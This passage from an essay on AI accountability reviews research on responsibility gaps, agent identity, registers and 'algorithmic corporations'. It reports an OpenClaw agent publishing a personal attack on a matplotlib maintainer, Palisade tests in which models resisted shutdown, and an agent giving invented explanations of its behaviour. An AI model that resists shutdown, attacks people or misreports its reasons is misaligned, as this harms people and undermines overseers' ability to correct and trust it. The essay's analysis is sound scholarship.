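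A bigger limitation is that the stories present as fact details that people would dispute after a real accident. In one, the AI "decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts, and in another the user is described as malicious. Nobody could tell the wholesaler's board with the same certainty whether the agent had made a choice, lost part of its context or followed a vague request.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held people responsible when the AI played the leading part. But Matthias argues that blaming people would sometimes be unjust, not that they would escape blame, so participants' ratings can't refute him. The study also doesn't test Elish's idea directly, because nobody in its stories has the job of watching the AI.

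The ratings can help predict how jurors, journalists or voters may react. That matters in court, because legal decisions about causes often depend on common sense. But the ratings are a poor guide to who ought to answer. If dividing the AI into two parts halves the user's rating, a company might deflect blame from its staff just by describing its software in more detail. However much blame people assign to an AI, the bank can't recover money from it. To decide who should answer, a forum needs to know who could have prevented the loss and who had agreed to be responsible for the system.

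### Is unaccountability built in?

Sometimes a forum can't find anyone to hold accountable. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some combinations of people, software and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", and they call this constitutive unaccountability. From 15 publications and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they identified 20 conditions that contribute to it and wrote a diagnostic question for each. Some are structural, such as a long chain of suppliers, some are technical, such as a model that nobody can interpret, and some come from people's beliefs and interests, as when a company insists that AI is too complex to govern.

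The conditions can reinforce each other. When a company keeps its model secret for commercial reasons, outsiders have a harder time understanding it, and people can't properly supervise a system they don't understand.

Nguyen and colleagues applied their questions to OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal AI agents, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. They drew partly on an incident from early 2026, in which an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python programming library. After its proposal failed, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers. The agent had a human-sounding identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

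Bovens's definition requires an actor, a forum and possible consequences. Other programmers were a forum of sorts, because they could read the attack and condemn it. The agent posted an apology and immediately went on proposing changes to other projects, so the forum could learn little from the apology about what the agent would do next. The operator could have explained how the agent was set up and could have faced consequences, but nobody knew whom to ask.

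The forum lacked the operator's name. A rule requiring every agent to have an identifiable operator would have provided it, if people had obeyed the rule. Nguyen and colleagues accept that changes like this can help. They place the conditions on a continuum and think that existing measures can fix some, while others need new laws or incentives. They consider accountability conceptually impossible only when people try to make the AI itself bear the blame, and even then governments can assign the responsibility to humans or restrict the system's use.

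Their claim is therefore weaker than "regardless of effort" suggests. They mean that no effort will succeed while the arrangement stays the same, which is nearly true by definition if nobody in it can answer for what the agent does.

The wholesaler does better on Bovens's test than OpenClaw's operator did. Its head of purchasing can explain why the spending limit ignored the total, the board can judge the explanation, and the company can pay the supplier. An actor has to explain its own conduct, and the wholesaler's conduct was connecting this model to its ordering system with such a weak limit. It can explain that even if nobody can explain why the model wrote "7741" instead of the code for tape.

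The purchasing agent would still fail several of the 20 questions, including whether it is a legal person and whether it can experience or learn from consequences. Every current AI system would fail at least some of these, so a high score doesn't by itself show that nobody can be held accountable. It is more informative to ask whether a particular person answers for the system and has the authority to intervene.

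### Could an agent answer for itself?

Cranefield and Oren are more optimistic about the role software could play. They ask what an agent would need in order to give and demand explanations itself.

The purchasing agent could report its ten orders, point to the confirmations it received and answer the board's questions. But a language model can write a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with what caused its behaviour, as the grocery agent did when asked about the eggs, so the board would have to check anything the agent wrote against the log.

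Sanctioning an agent is harder still. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. This works only if its designers built it to respond to the prospect of a sanction. Accountability can also lead to other remedies, such as correcting the error, compensating the victim and preventing a repeat. The purchasing agent could try to cancel the orders, but it couldn't compensate anyone because it owns nothing. Its developer could change it to prevent a repeat.

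### Which agent would answer?

To hold an agent to account, people would first have to work out which agent it was. If the wholesaler shut down its purchasing agent to punish it, identical copies would keep working for other wholesalers. If the developer replaced the model overnight, the agent that answered the board's questions on Tuesday might differ from the one that placed the orders on Monday. And if one agent chose the product while another placed the order, the board would have to decide whether to treat them as a single wrongdoer.

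Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to the human principal behind the AI, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into separate, lasting agents that each have a coherent set of goals. A court needs only thin identity to make the wholesaler pay, but it would need thick identity to penalise an AI system in a way that changed its behaviour.

They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty does, and only punishing both will deter them. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair, depending on whether they share goals.

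Tests by the research organisation Palisade Research provide a little evidence on how models treat their copies. Some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when told that they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But the result may show only that dramatic wording changes what a model writes. Researchers can't yet read a model's goals from its weights, and two copies may behave alike for different reasons.

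Arbel and colleagues argue that thick identity is worth the trouble. Holding only the human principal liable, they say, would be like punishing a shop, but never the employee, when an employee attacks somebody. The employer can't watch everyone all the time, but the employee can decide not to attack. Likewise, people can't check every decision an AI agent makes, and the agent would hardly be useful if they had to.

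The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an agent can be modified in ways that an employee can't. The wholesaler can remove the agent's ordering tool or cap its total spending without watching any of its decisions, and the developer can retrain the model. Penalising the agent itself would make more sense if it ran for years, controlled a lot of money and reliably took legal risks into account.

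### A registered owner or a legal person?

Blycha and colleagues propose something simpler, a register that would link each agent to a legal person who answers for it. Software would check each of the agent's actions as it happened against legal terms, and the responsible person could revoke the agent's authority. This would provide thin identity without anyone having to decide what goals the agent has or how many agents there are.

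A register helps only if people use it. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff at most organisations already use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They also warn about unregistered agents that could copy themselves. They propose that organisations deal only with registered agents, which would put pressure on anyone who wanted an agent to do business to register it. This rule would have been less effective against the OpenClaw agent, which needed only a website to publish its attack.

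Arbel and colleagues go further and propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership, but AI systems would run it. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. To act for the company, an AI would need a digital key or a more limited token derived from it. Anything done with a valid key or token would legally be the company's act, so the company couldn't argue that one of its AIs had exceeded its authority.

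The owner's name provides thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself, because an AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. The AIs managing an A-corp would have reason to protect its assets, to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and to avoid lawsuits. A-corps whose AIs chose badly would lose their money and disappear. The law would treat each A-corp as one agent, so nobody would have to settle how many agents were inside it.

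The most obvious objection is that an A-corp could protect the people behind it from its debts. Suppose the wholesaler moves its purchasing agent into an A-corp and gives the company 10,000 euros. If the A-corp places the ten orders in its own name, it owes the supplier 48,000 euros but can pay only 10,000, so the supplier may lose 38,000. If the wholesaler had instead registered the agent under its own name, the wholesaler would owe the whole amount.

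Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They argue that courts can already make owners pay if a company has too little capital or hides a fraud, and that owners would remain liable for harm they ordered. They would accept stricter rules, even unlimited liability, if experience showed they were needed. But the supplier would have to win a second argument in court to get its money. Requiring A-corps to hold enough capital or insurance before trading would protect the supplier better.

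Other critics would ban such companies altogether, including the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who expects businesses run by algorithms to be useful mostly for crime. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. Those laws might not stop an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company, not the software. Delaware's company law is a more direct obstacle because it requires corporate directors to be human. The European Parliament was more open to legal personhood for AI in 2017, when it suggested a category of "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage.

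The plan also gives AI systems control over money and computing power. Safety researchers fear that a system with harmful goals would try to acquire these resources, but Arbel and colleagues argue that a court can influence an AI that depends on them by threatening to take them away. That threat might deter an agent from deliberate fraud. It wouldn't prevent the ten orders if the agent confused two product codes or the harness dropped the earlier orders from the agent's context, because a penalty can't deter a mistake that the agent doesn't detect.

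Legal personhood would solve only part of the accountability problem. An A-corp could compensate the supplier from its own account, but somebody would still have to explain why it had no limit on its total spending. Its owner might know nothing about the orders, and its AI managers might produce an explanation as worthless as the grocery agent's. The law could require the owner to keep the records and send someone who understood them, but then a human would have to answer for the agent, as under a register.
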